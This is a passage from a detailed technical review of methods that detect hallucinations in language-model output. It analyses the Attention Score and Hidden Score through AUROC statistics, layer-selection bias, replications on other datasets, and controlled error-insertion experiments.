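| Hidden Score | Llama-2-7B | 20 | 58.44 | 11.98% |
| Hidden Score | Vicuna-7B | 15 | 58.22 | 10.18% |
| Hidden Score | Llama-3-8B | 15 | 57.10 | 10.78% |
| INSIDE | Llama-2-7B | – | 59.03 | 13.17% |
| Windowed entropy (most uncertain stretch of the answer) | Llama-2-7B | – | 56.90 | 2.99% |
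| FAVA model | Llama-2-7B | – | 53.29 | – |
| Self-Prompt | Llama-2-7B | – | 50.30 | – |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | Llama-2-7B | – | 50.08 | – |

With Llama-2, the Attention Score's AUROC is 13 points higher than INSIDE's. The lead nearly disappears when false alarms have to be rare, where the Attention Score catches 25 of the 167 hallucinated answers, compared with 22 for INSIDE and 20 for the Hidden Score. Sriramanan and colleagues acknowledge that detection at low false-positive rates needs the most improvement. If one answer in ten were hallucinated, and a detector caught 15 per cent of those while flagging 5 per cent of the correct ones, three out of four flagged answers would be correct.

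The three scoring models gave similar results, but the tests were not independent, because the models are closely related (Vicuna is a chat model built on Llama) and all scored the same 334 answers. The Llama-3 results may also contain a copying error. Their printed AUROC, accuracy and detection rate match Llama-2's to two decimals for perplexity (how improbable the answer is under the model) and both entropy scores, which is very unlikely to happen by chance with two different models.

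A detector could also gain a little by distinguishing between the models that wrote the answers, since 70.2 per cent of the smaller Llama-2's answers contained errors, compared with 59.8 per cent of ChatGPT's. But this can't explain much of the result. If the 334 answers have the same mix of models as the full set, a score based solely on which model wrote each answer would reach an AUROC of only about 55.

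### Sampling error and the choice of layer

Sriramanan and colleagues give no error bars, on the grounds that rerunning the scores on the same answers gives exactly the same values. That is true, but a different sample of answers would give different values. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, provide a formula for this sampling error. For an AUROC of θ (on the scale from 0 to 1), with *n* hallucinated and *n* correct answers, the standard error is

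$$
\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)+(n-1)(Q_1+Q_2-2\theta^2)}{n^2}},
\qquad
Q_1=\frac{\theta}{2-\theta},\quad Q_2=\frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}.
$$

Here $Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random hallucinated answers both score above a random correct one, and $Q_2$ the chance that one hallucinated answer scores above two correct ones. With θ = 0.7234 and *n* = 167, the standard error is 0.028, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 67 to 78 for the Attention Score's AUROC. The Hidden Score's interval is about 52 to 65, which easily includes INSIDE's 59.03.

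These intervals assume that the layer was fixed in advance, but Sriramanan and colleagues computed results for all 32 layers and reported the best one, choosing it on the same answers they used to test the score. Picking the best of many noisy results makes a method look better than it is. If a score carried no information and its results varied independently across the 32 layers, the best layer would still reach an AUROC of about 56.5 on average, and it would exceed 59 about 7 per cent of the time.

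Real layers do not vary independently, so the actual bias is smaller. The Hidden Score's performance is very stable from layer to layer, so the choice of layer probably added little to its 58. The Attention Score's 72 is too high for selection alone to explain, but its performance varies widely between layers. With Llama-2, at the 5 per cent limit, layer 19 detects 39 of the hallucinated answers (23.35 per cent), while layer 21 detects only 25 despite its slightly higher AUROC.

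Sriramanan and colleagues reply that a user needs only a few labelled answers to find a good layer. They plotted the results by layer for subsets of 5, 20 and 50 pairs, and the general pattern resembled that of the full dataset. In the full dataset, layers 19 to 23 were all close to the best for the Attention Score. If those five layers had the same true AUROC, picking the one with the highest measured AUROC would overstate the true value by an average of at most about 3 points.

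The reply is reasonable for 50 pairs but doubtful for 5. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an AUROC near 72 a standard error of about 17 points with 5 pairs, 8 with 20 and 5 with 50. Comparisons between layers are more precise because every layer scores the same answers, but a poor layer could still easily have the highest AUROC on 5 pairs. Mishra and colleagues estimate that labelling takes ten minutes per answer, so 50 pairs would take one annotator about 17 hours.

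The plots also don't show how well the chosen layer works on new answers, because the subsets come from the same dataset as the full results. A stricter test would use some of the pairs to choose the layer and the rest to evaluate it, as *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* does.

The best layer also changes with the data. On FAVA-Annotation it was always near or past the middle of the network, but for unverifiable statements alone it was layer 5, and early layers also did well on the sentences from GPT-3 described below. A poor choice of layer can hurt other detectors too. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), one selection rule gave classifiers trained on a Llama model's hidden states a lower average AUROC than lexical similarity, a simple baseline based on wording.

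### Why the baselines did so poorly

Sriramanan and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate the extra answers for SelfCheckGPT and INSIDE, although ChatGPT and Llama-2 had written the answers in FAVA-Annotation. SelfCheckGPT is meant to compare an answer with others from the same model, but here it could only measure whether the answer agreed with what a different model tended to write.

SelfCheckGPT-Prompt used Llama-2-7B to judge whether the extra answers supported each sentence. This is the default in the released code when no paid service is available. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had found in *SelfCheckGPT* that the original LLaMA could not do this task effectively, so the AUROC of 50.08 may reflect the choice of model more than the method. Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that the method may lose accuracy when it averages over a whole passage, but in the original tests its passage averages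 had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings.

Because INSIDE compares only the extra answers, it gives the same score to every answer to a prompt, true or false. It still slightly outperformed the Hidden Score, which suggests that differences in difficulty between prompts alone predict errors about as well as the Hidden Score does. The log-determinant scores could benefit from these differences too, because they include the prompt tokens. FAVA-Annotation originally had three answers per prompt, so researchers could check whether they do by comparing only answers to the same prompt.

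The FAVA model was at a disadvantage too. Mishra and colleagues designed it to work with retrieved documents, which it presumably lacked in a test without references. Sriramanan and colleagues also reduced its output to a yes-or-no verdict, so AUROC could not measure any finer ranking.

Classifiers trained on labelled hidden states from Llama-2 reached AUROCs of 55.76 at layer 20 and 56.52 at layer 30. They had only a couple of hundred training examples, each with 4,096 entries per hidden state, because about 100 of the 334 answers were set aside for testing. A logistic regression, also trained on labelled data, combined the log-determinant and output-probability scores but did not appreciably improve on the Attention Score alone.

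### Sentences written by GPT-3

The second collection comes from Manakul and colleagues, who had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled each of the 1,908 sentences as accurate or as containing minor or major errors. Both kinds of error count as hallucination, so 1,392 sentences (72.96 per cent) are hallucinated.

Both papers report AUC-PR, the area under the precision–recall curve, because the data contains more hallucinated sentences than non-hallucinated ones. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated sentences that the detector flags. Random guessing would score 72.96 on this measure, which is the percentage of sentences in the data that are hallucinated.

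| Method | Source | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Manakul and colleagues | 72.96 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt with Llama-2 | Sriramanan and colleagues | 72.84 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt with Llama-3 | Sriramanan and colleagues | 75.06 |
| Attention Score with Llama-3 | Sriramanan and colleagues | 79.96 |
| Attention Score with Llama-2 | Sriramanan and colleagues | 80.04 |
| Average entropy from LLaMA-30B | Manakul and colleagues | 80.80 |
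| SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore | Manakul and colleagues | 81.96 |
| Average log-probability from GPT-3 itself | Manakul and colleagues | 83.21 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | Manakul and colleagues | 92.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt with ChatGPT | Manakul and colleagues | 93.42 |

Sriramanan and colleagues compare the Attention Score only with their own versions of SelfCheckGPT-Prompt, one of which performs no better than guessing. The Attention Score is about 7 points above chance, but every variant of SelfCheckGPT in the original paper did better on the same sentences. Sriramanan and colleagues suspect the original results were biased because GPT-3 wrote the extra answers and similar models then judged them. This cannot explain the 92.50 for the variant that uses an entailment model, since that model is much smaller and of a different kind. The original SelfCheckGPT takes far more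 computation, so the Attention Score could still be useful where speed matters.

The other figures for this collection are hard to interpret. The Attention Score's accuracy with Llama-2 is 58.91 per cent, but flagging every sentence as hallucinated would be right 72.96 per cent of the time. With false positives limited to 5 per cent, the score detects 9.41 per cent of the hallucinated sentences.

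The setup may also make the task harder for a score that averages over tokens. Sriramanan and colleagues score each sentence together with all earlier sentences in its passage, because a sentence may make little sense alone. By the eighth sentence, most of the average comes from the previous seven. A second version of the Attention Score, which adds GPT-3's extra answers to the prompt, was no better, at 79.46 with Llama-2.

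### Summaries and inserted errors

For the third collection, Sriramanan and colleagues took the summaries of news articles in RAGTruth and counted a summary as hallucinated if annotators had marked any part of it. Llama-2-7B scored its own summaries (the "white-box" setting) and those of four other models (the "black-box" setting). The sample sizes can be inferred from the detection rates. For GPT-4, for example, the rates are all multiples of 1/27, which implies 27 hallucinated summaries and 27 correct ones.

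| Model that wrote the summaries | Hallucinated summaries | Hidden Score AUROC | Attention Score AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (white-box) | 221 | 54.11 | 54.19 |
| Llama-2-13B | 145 | 59.67 | 60.05 |
| Llama-2-70B | 101 | 59.31 | 60.01 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 61.87 | 63.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 193 | 53.68 | 55.37 |
| Black-box average | 466 | 57.24 | 58.30 |

The black-box averages for the Attention Score and Hidden Score are above chance, with an uncertainty of about 4 points either way. The Attention Score is ahead by about 1 point, which is well within that uncertainty. The output-probability scores averaged between 51.68 and 54.58, and the Attention Score is about 4 points above the best entropy score. These leads are smaller than its large lead on FAVA-Annotation.

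Sriramanan and colleagues observe that detection works better on answers from larger models, but the figures for GPT-4 have an uncertainty of about 15 points either way, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 did no better than the 13-billion one. The white-box result is also hard to distinguish from chance. There is no sign that the signal is clearest when a model scores its own text, as one might expect if its internal states reveal its own mistakes. The gap between the two settings is small enough to be chance.

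The fourth collection consists of 250 correct texts from FAVA's training data and the same texts with inserted errors. Each prompt includes references. Mishra and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert the errors one type at a time, although Sriramanan and colleagues name GPT-3 as the model used. The texts based on Wikipedia have an average of 3.1 inserted errors each.

With Llama-2, windowed entropy had an AUROC of 77.00 and perplexity 74.20, compared with 69.57 for the Attention Score and 51.44 for the Hidden Score. With Llama-3, entropy over the whole answer had an AUROC of 79.24 and the Attention Score 71.91. When false positives were limited to 5 per cent with Llama-2, windowed entropy detected 34 per cent of the altered texts and the Attention Score 11.6 per cent.

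The Hidden Score was no better than guessing, even at its best layer. This may be because the references take up much of the average, so differences between prompts hide the effect of a few altered words. AUROC compares each altered text with all 250 originals, not just its own. Comparing each altered text only with its own original would remove the differences between prompts, but Sriramanan and colleagues don't report how often the altered text scores higher in such pairs.

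### Results by type of error

Mishra and colleagues distinguish six types of error and illustrate them with statements about the footballer Lionel Messi. An entity error gets one detail wrong, such as Messi's birthday. A relation error misstates how things are connected, such as by saying Messi acquired the club Paris Saint-Germain. Invented content describes something that doesn't exist, such as an "airplane kick". The other types are subjective claims, unverifiable claims and whole sentences that contradict the evidence.

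Sriramanan and colleagues tested five of these types separately on FAVA-Annotation with equal numbers of hallucinated and comparison answers. They list contradictory sentences among the types they considered but give no results for them.

| Type of error | Pairs | Hidden Score AUROC (layer) | Attention Score AUROC (layer) | Best output-probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 187 | 67.93 (20) | 64.64 (20) | 60.14 |
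| Relation | 25 | 58.72 (21) | 64.32 (21) | 58.08 |
| Invented | 60 | 80.53 (20) | 75.22 (20) | 69.03 |
| Subjective | 91 | 56.32 (15) | 67.14 (21) | 61.15 |
| Unverifiable | 87 | 63.32 (20) | 67.83 (5) | 60.22 |

Both scores reached their highest AUROC in any of the tests on invented content, where the Hidden Score led by 5 points. With 60 pairs, the uncertainty is about 8 points either way for the Hidden Score and 9 for the Attention Score, so the lead could be due to chance. Both values are still well above the 61 or so that the best of 32 independent, uninformative layers would reach on average. For relation errors, with only 25 pairs, the same chance level is about 67, and neither score reached it, so those results are no evidence that the scores detect such errors.

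It is also unclear whether the comparison groups consist of answers with no errors at all or answers that merely lack the error type being tested. The entity test has 187 pairs, more than the 167 in the main test, which suggests the second. If all the tests used the same layer and comparison answers, the overall AUROC would be roughly a weighted average of the values for each error type. But the Hidden Score's overall 58.44 is below four of its five values, and the Attention Score's 72.34 is above four of its five. Unless the missing type behaves very differently from the rest, the comparison answers probably changed from test to test, which could account for some of the differences between error types.

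## Do the results hold on other data and models?

In the first tests, the Attention Score reached an AUROC of 0.72 on a set of 334 answers. Other researchers have since run it with newer models on tens of thousands of answers, mostly short replies to factual questions. It usually did worse in those tests, although the self-weights it is calculated from contained more information than the score.

### Six sets of questions

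*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* tested three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5, on six question-answering datasets of 817 to about 10,000 questions each. The prompt gave five short worked examples and asked for an answer "as briefly as possible". GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the reference answers. The paper counts incorrect answers as hallucinations and leaves out refusals.

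The Attention Score barely beat guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.54 and a range of 0.49 to 0.59 across the 18 combinations of model and dataset. These figures combine all the layers of a model, whereas Sriramanan and colleagues report the best single layer. Using the best layer here raises the average to 0.60, still far below 0.72.

The short answers are probably part of the reason. With this prompt, a text usually has more than 100 tokens, and the answer may be only a few of them, so differences between the questions could easily hide a change in the answer's self-weights.

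The best layer also varied. Sriramanan and colleagues recommend layers around the 20th, but the first layer did best in 7 of the 18 combinations. The hidden states that enter this layer represent each token without context, so its self-weights depend only on which tokens the text contains and in what order. A signal in the first layer is therefore more likely to reflect the wording or length of the text than any information the model has about the answer.

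### Keeping the heads separate

The same paper reports results for a logistic regression trained on the log-determinants, with one input for each head in each layer. This small classifier, often called a probe, multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.85 and averaged 0.78.

The results for Phi-3.5 show where the improvement comes from.

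| Detector | CoQA | HaluEval | NQ-Open | SQuAD v2 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score, all layers | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Attention Score, best layer | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the heads of one layer | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Probe on all heads and layers | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

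All four detectors use only self-weights. If $x_{l,i}$ is the log-determinant value for head *i* in layer *l*, the Attention Score over all layers and the probe compute

$$
\sum_{l,i}x_{l,i}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
b+\sum_{l,i}w_{l,i}\,x_{l,i} ,
$$

where *b* and the weights $w_{l,i}$ come from labelled answers. The Attention Score is the special case in which every head has the same weight.

Equal weights lose information when heads respond in opposite directions. Suppose hallucinated answers score one standard deviation higher than correct ones in one head and one standard deviation lower in another, and the two heads vary independently with normal distributions. Adding the two values cancels the difference and gives an AUROC of 0.5. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.84. The probe uses labels to learn which head to subtract, and it can also learn to give little weight to heads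 whose values vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

Tests on individual heads support this explanation. In 40 to 91 per cent of heads, depending on the model and dataset, the log-determinants of hallucinated and correct answers differed by more than chance would normally produce. Most of these differences could be tiny, because with 4,000 answers of each kind, even a head with an AUROC of 0.513 would pass such a test. The tests also did not record the direction of each difference, so they don't show how much of the signal cancels out and how much is hidden by random variation.

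In the same paper, the eigenvalues of each attention map's Laplacian raised the probe's average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.82. These eigenvalues also lie on a diagonal, but they include the attention each token receives, which the log-determinant leaves out.

### What the probe may have learned

Phi-3.5 has 32 layers of 32 heads, so its probe has 1,024 inputs and can fit accidental patterns in its training data. On TruthfulQA, where at most about 650 answers were available for training, the probe's AUROC was 0.97 on the training answers and 0.76 on new ones. On TriviaQA, which is much larger, it was 0.88 on the training answers and 0.85 on new ones.

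Like the original scores, the probe covers the prompt as well as the answer, so it could do well by recognising the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. This would still be useful for deciding when to distrust a model, but it would not show that false text changes the self-weights. The results cannot separate these two possibilities because each dataset contains only one answer per question for a given model, and more data of the same kind would not solve this.

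Changing the prompt made little difference when a new probe was trained for each prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, four prompts gave AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.86. Probes did worse on datasets they weren't trained on. With the same model, the average AUROC was 0.80 when training and test questions came from the same dataset and 0.67 when they came from different ones.

Most of that loss involved two datasets, CoQA and TruthfulQA. Probes trained on other datasets scored only 0.55 to 0.58 on CoQA, which has conversational questions, and probes trained on TruthfulQA did poorly on every other dataset. Among the remaining four, the average fell only from 0.80 to 0.75. So some of what a probe learns about the heads carries over to other datasets, at least when the questions are similar and the model is the same. A probe cannot be used on a model with a different number of heads or layers, because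 its inputs would not match.

### Higher figures in 2026

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, which shares two authors with the 2025 paper, repeated the comparison on seven datasets with four models. Two datasets of maths word problems and one model, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters), were new. GPT-4.1 judged most of the answers, and a program checked those for one of the maths datasets.

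In the 2026 paper, the Attention Score had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.77, clearly better than in 2025. The two papers share 15 combinations of model and dataset. On these, at the same sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), the score averaged 0.54 in 2025 and 0.69 in 2026. The per-head probe averaged 0.78 in both papers.

The 2026 paper does not explain the increase. The probe did equally well in both years, so probably the self-weights contained about as much information as before and the plain sum captured more of it. The prompts had changed, which could alter the share of the text that belongs to the answer. The sum may also have combined heads and layers differently. Choosing the best layer cannot fully explain the increase, because it would have raised the 2025 average only to 0.61.

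The 2026 paper also does not state whether its AUROC figures treat high or low scores as the sign of hallucination. Sriramanan and colleagues proposed that higher values indicate hallucination, but the paper describes them as finding lower values for hallucinated text. If it treated low scores as the sign, an AUROC of 0.69 would correspond to 0.31 under the original rule, and the result would contradict the original finding. Reversing the direction cannot explain the whole change, since it would turn the 2025 average of 0.54 into 0.46.

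The paper's own sink probe, which uses the largest amounts of attention that tokens receive in each head, came first in 23 of the 28 combinations. The log-determinant probe had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.86. It came first once, on one of the maths sets with Llama-3.2-3B, where it got 0.81 and the sink probe got 0.76.

### Six sources in HaluBench

A user without labels for a new topic can't train a probe, and may have to choose a layer using answers about another topic. Volodichev and colleagues tested this case in October 2026 on HaluBench, a collection of questions, supporting texts and answers from six sources. They ran Qwen3-8B on each answer together with its supporting text. An answer counted as hallucinated if the supporting text did not back it up.

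They scored only the answer tokens, unlike in the tests with short answers. They also removed most of the answers from one source, HaluEval, because answer length alone was almost enough to predict the label. For each source, they used about 150 labelled answers to choose a layer and 138 to 166 others for testing.

For each source, the table gives the AUROC when the layer was chosen on that source and the range of AUROCs when it was chosen on each of the other five. It also gives the result for RAUQ, the detector from *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*.

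| Source tested | Attention Score, layer from same source | Attention Score, layer from another source | RAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.59 | 0.42–0.65 | 0.58 |
| CovidQA | 0.55 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.67 |
| PubMedQA | 0.68 | 0.45–0.62 | 0.66 |
| FinanceBench | 0.45 | 0.44–0.53 | 0.52 |
| DROP | 0.58 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.66 |
| HaluEval | 0.88 | 0.59–0.81 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

When the layer was chosen on the same source, the results ranged from 0.45 to 0.88. The highest, on HaluEval, is an outlier, and without it the average would be 0.57. Choosing the layer on another source lowered the results by 0.05 on average, but by much more in some cases. On HaluEval, the layer chosen on CovidQA gave 0.59 instead of 0.88. On RAGTruth, layers chosen on three of the other sources gave results below 0.5, which means that hallucinated answers tended to score lower than correct ones.

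These figures are uncertain because each test set is small. The median 95 per cent interval is ±0.09, and the intervals range from ±0.03 to ±0.12. At ±0.09, only PubMedQA and HaluEval in the first column would be clearly above chance. The intervals should probably be a little wider, because the calculation treats answers about related texts as independent.

Choosing a layer from labelled answers can be unreliable. On CovidQA, the layer that looked best on the dataset's own labelled answers scored 0.55 on its test answers, and the layers chosen on each of the other five sources did better. About 150 labelled answers were not enough to find the best layer here, although Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that a few are enough to find a good one. Pooling the labels from all six sources gave an average of 0.60, no better than choosing a layer separately for each source.

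RAUQ needs no fitting, so it has no choice of layer to transfer. It selects a few heads and combines their attention to the preceding token with the model's confidence in each token. Its average of 0.66 was higher than the Attention Score's, even when the Attention Score had labels from the same source. The lead is modest, and the Attention Score was slightly ahead on three of the six sources. RAUQ's results show that a detector can select useful heads without labels. Because RAUQ also uses output probabilities, the comparison does not show whether a token's attention to the previous token is more informative than its attention to itself.

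None of the detectors tested did well on FinanceBench, whose questions are about company filings. Volodichev and colleagues tried five published methods and a simplified version of one of them, and none scored above 0.53.

### A search that dropped the self-weights

Volodichev and colleagues also looked for a small set of attention statistics to use in a trained detector. They began with 22 candidates, including the average log self-weight, and removed one at a time, checking how well the rest detected hallucinations. The search used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers based on supplied documents.

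The seven remaining statistics describe how concentrated a token's attention is and how much of it goes to the first token. The average log self-weight was not among them. This suggests that it added little to the other statistics, though it could still be informative alone. A token's self-weight usually falls when its attention concentrates on the first token, so the two measures overlap. The search also used only induction heads, which copy from earlier text, so it would have missed useful self-weights in other heads.

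With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the seven statistics gave an AUROC of only 0.66 on the HaluBench answers taken together. A classifier trained on the hidden states of one middle layer got 0.85, and one trained on the attention that tokens receive in all heads got 0.88. Each classifier learned from about 4,200 labelled answers, far more than the Attention Score needs to choose a layer.

### Little evidence on the Hidden Score

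Of the two scores, the two papers on attention maps and the paper by Volodichev and colleagues tested only the Attention Score. Yeats and colleagues tested the Hidden Score on answers into which they had inserted specific errors, and *CLAWS* used it to detect creativity, which is a different task. The evidence on how well the Hidden Score detects ordinary hallucinations therefore comes mainly from the original paper, where its performance was often close to chance.

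Classifiers trained on hidden states can use the directions of the vectors, which the Hidden Score ignores, so their success does not fill this gap. The Hidden Score also has not been tested in the way that revealed the extra information in self-weights. A layer has only one Hidden Score, so there are no heads to separate, but a probe could take every layer's score as input. A more detailed probe could use the individual singular values.

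Larger benchmarks offer some indirect evidence. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors, including INSIDE, which applies a log-determinant to several sampled answers. Four of its six datasets put the correct answer in the prompt, so detectors could score well by picking up differences in wording. On the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, every detector that did not use labels stayed near chance. On HaluBench, the best classifiers trained on hidden states had AUROCs of about 0.91.

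On RAGTruth, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that the dataset remains unsolved for methods based on internal states. But Volodichev and colleagues reached about 0.86 on its question-answering portion with hidden-state classifiers. They trained on 3,921 answers, compared with 400 in *PARALLAX*, and used only one of the dataset's tasks, so either difference could explain the gap. Answer length alone reached about 0.70 on that portion, so some of the 0.86 may reflect length rather than an internal signal of error.

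Li and colleagues also found that a detector's performance depends on the task and the model. Their benchmark covers 17 datasets, including question answering, summaries, computer code and the use of software tools. Access to hidden states or attention maps improved the best results, but did not make detectors reliably better than those that use only text or output probabilities. Hidden Score's performance on one model and one kind of question would therefore be weak evidence of its performance elsewhere.

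## Which errors move the scores, and in which direction?

In ordinary test data, true and false answers also differ in length, wording and topic. To separate these effects, Yeats and colleagues built answers from a template and gave each faulty version one defect. They scored the answers by teacher forcing with Llama-3.1-8B.

A correct response repeats the question and adds a number, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." There are 550 questions: 400 multiplications of numbers from 40 to 59, 70 dates of historical events, and 80 about how often a word appears in a sequence. Each of the five defects has three levels of severity:

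- **Factual error:** The response gives a wrong number. At the highest level, products are off by 100 to 999, dates by 21 to 50 years and counts by 3.
- **Low confidence:** The word "probably", "maybe" or "not" comes before the number.
- **Irrelevance:** The response stays the same, but the prompt asks a different question. At the highest level, that question is on another topic.
- **Incoherence:** The response appears two, three or four times, with a wrong number each time except the last.
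- **Incompleteness:** The response stops after 90, 80 or 70 per cent of its length.

### Wrong numbers

The table gives the AUROC for the smallest and largest factual errors. Each figure is the highest across the 32 layers, so they are all somewhat inflated.

| Topic | Hidden Score, small errors | Hidden Score, large errors | Attention Score, small errors | Attention Score, large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
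| Multiplication | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| History | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Counting | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| All three pooled | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Both scores were higher for wrong numbers, as Sriramanan and colleagues proposed, and larger errors were easier to detect. The Hidden Score did best on multiplication but was no better than guessing on counting, where the uncertainty is about ±0.09 because there were 80 questions. The Attention Score detected large errors in dates and counts better than the Hidden Score did.

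The right and wrong versions share every token before the number, so only the number and the few tokens after it can change the score. In a 40-token text, four such tokens account for a tenth of the average. The multiplication questions also have almost the same wording and length, so a small change is easy to detect. In a 400-token article, the same change would have a tenth of the effect, and the rest of the text would vary much more.

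Length and copying are poor explanations for these results, because a wrong number usually has as many digits as the right one and the multiplication questions contain neither number. But parity is at least one remaining surface cue, since three quarters of the correct products are even, compared with only about 47 per cent of the products with small errors. A score based only on whether the number was odd would reach an AUROC of about 0.64, which is not far below the Attention Score's 0.71 but can't explain the Hidden Score's 0.88.

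The best layer for large errors, counting from 0, was 30 or 31 for multiplication and 14 to 16 for the other two topics. Both are outside the range of 19 to 23 that Sriramanan and colleagues found best for the Attention Score on their main dataset.

### Why pooling the topics hid the errors

The pooled test combined 75 of the multiplications with all the questions on dates and counts. The AUROC for large errors fell to 0.57 for the Hidden Score and 0.60 for the Attention Score. Yeats and colleagues attribute this to domain shift, meaning that typical scores differ more between topics than between right and wrong answers.

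A simple calculation shows how large the shift must be. Suppose the three topics are equally common and their scores do not overlap at all. A random wrong answer and a random correct one come from the same topic a third of the time, and the AUROC for that topic then applies. Otherwise the topics alone determine which answer scores higher, and the wrong one does so half the time. This gives

$$
\text{pooled AUROC}\;=\;\tfrac13\,(\text{average AUROC within topics})\;+\;\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12 .
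$$

For large errors, the average within topics is 0.71 for the Hidden Score and 0.75 for the Attention Score, so the formula gives pooled values of 0.57 and 0.58. The measured pooled values were 0.57 and 0.60, so pooling lowered the values about as much as it would if the topics did not overlap at all. The close match is partly luck, because the figures for separate topics come from different layers, while each pooled figure comes from a single layer.

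Yeats and colleagues found that the Attention Score was least affected by domain shift. They suggest this is because softmax puts attention weights on a common scale, whereas the scale of the hidden states can vary. The Hidden Score also varied much more on counting questions than on multiplication. Differences in scale could be one reason, but the counting questions also differ more from one another, since the same word can appear from 3 to 12 times.

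By contrast, Sriramanan and colleagues describe the Attention Score as consistent across domains. Its averages on the three parts of their main dataset differed by at most 0.18, from −4.94 for Open Assistant prompts to −5.12 for WebNLG prompts. Whether that difference is small depends on how far apart the scores of true and false answers are, which they do not report. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the overall AUROC of 0.72 implies a gap of about 0.84 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the gap would be 0.17, so moving from Open Assistant to WebNLG would shift the average score about as much as a hallucination does.

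The two findings are therefore compatible. The three parts of that dataset all contain passages written by similar chat models, so they probably differ less than multiplication and history do. A user who sets one threshold for many topics would still need to check the gap between true and false answers in each topic.

### Copying, repetition and length

The table shows pooled results for the other four defects at their highest severity. It includes matrix entropy, the scale-free measure of how evenly the hidden states spread over directions.

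| Defect | Hidden Score | Attention Score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" before the right number | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Response to a question on another topic | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Response cut off at 70 per cent | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Four responses, the first three wrong | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The first row is supposed to measure low confidence, but "The answer is not 2438" is a confident denial of a true statement, which is closer to a factual error. For the milder words, Yeats and colleagues find no strong relationship between the scores and verbal confidence.

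Neither score measures falsehood in general. The irrelevant responses are true, because each one correctly answers the question it repeats, but they scored much higher than correct, relevant responses. The repeated responses contain three false numbers, yet nearly all of them scored below the correct ones in every layer, since the best results from any layer were 0.03 and 0.08.

Based on the formulas, copying may explain this difference, though the experiment did not test it separately. A correct response copies the question from the prompt. This should lower both scores, because copied words add little to the span of the hidden states and some heads can attend to the first copy. A response about another topic has much less to copy, so both scores should rise. This explanation fits the pooled test, where the Hidden Score detected irrelevance best at layer 0 and the Attention Score at layer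 5. In these early layers, hidden states still depend heavily on the words themselves.

Incoherent responses have the opposite effect because they repeat the same sentence up to four times. They are also longer, and longer texts tend to have lower scores. If the prompt and the correct response had 25 tokens each and attention were uniform, the Attention Score would be −2.97. Cutting the response to 18 tokens would raise the score to −2.83, and using four copies of the response would lower it to −3.85. These changes match the direction of the results for incomplete and incoherent responses.

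Matrix entropy provides a further check on whether length affects the scores, because its maximum, the logarithm of the number of tokens, rises with length. If length matters, entropy should move in the opposite direction to the two scores, and it does for both defects. On multiplication, where the texts are most alike, the Hidden Score and Attention Score had AUROCs of 0.99 for cut-off responses and 0.00 for repeated ones, while entropy had 0.00 and 0.99.

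This explanation has limits. Cutting off a response shortens it, removes part of the copied question, and puts an end-of-text marker in an unusual place, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes. The explanation also does not cover wrong numbers, which change the length and the amount of copying very little. The scores probably respond to several properties of a text, with factual error among the weaker ones.

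Yeats and colleagues point out that a threshold that flags high scores will miss incoherent answers. Sriramanan and colleagues noticed a similar problem with perplexity, where low values helped detect entity errors and high values helped detect relation errors. They suggest flagging scores in certain intervals instead of everything above one threshold. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores could catch irrelevant and incoherent answers. But it would also flag correct answers at both ends, so each cut-off would have to be stricter to keep the same false-alarm rate.

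### Comparing an answer with altered copies

To reduce domain shift, Yeats and colleagues compare each answer with versions of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the response and score the six altered texts. If *f* is the original text's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the six altered scores, the normalised score is

$$
f^{*}=\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma}.
$$

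Suppose a correct response has an Attention Score of −5.00 and its six altered versions score −4.96, −4.96, −4.95, −4.95, −4.94 and −4.94. Their mean is −4.95 and their standard deviation is about 0.008, so the normalised score is about −6. If the original number is wrong, most of the altered numbers are wrong too, and the normalised score should be close to zero. A topic that raises all seven scores by the same amount does not change the normalised score.

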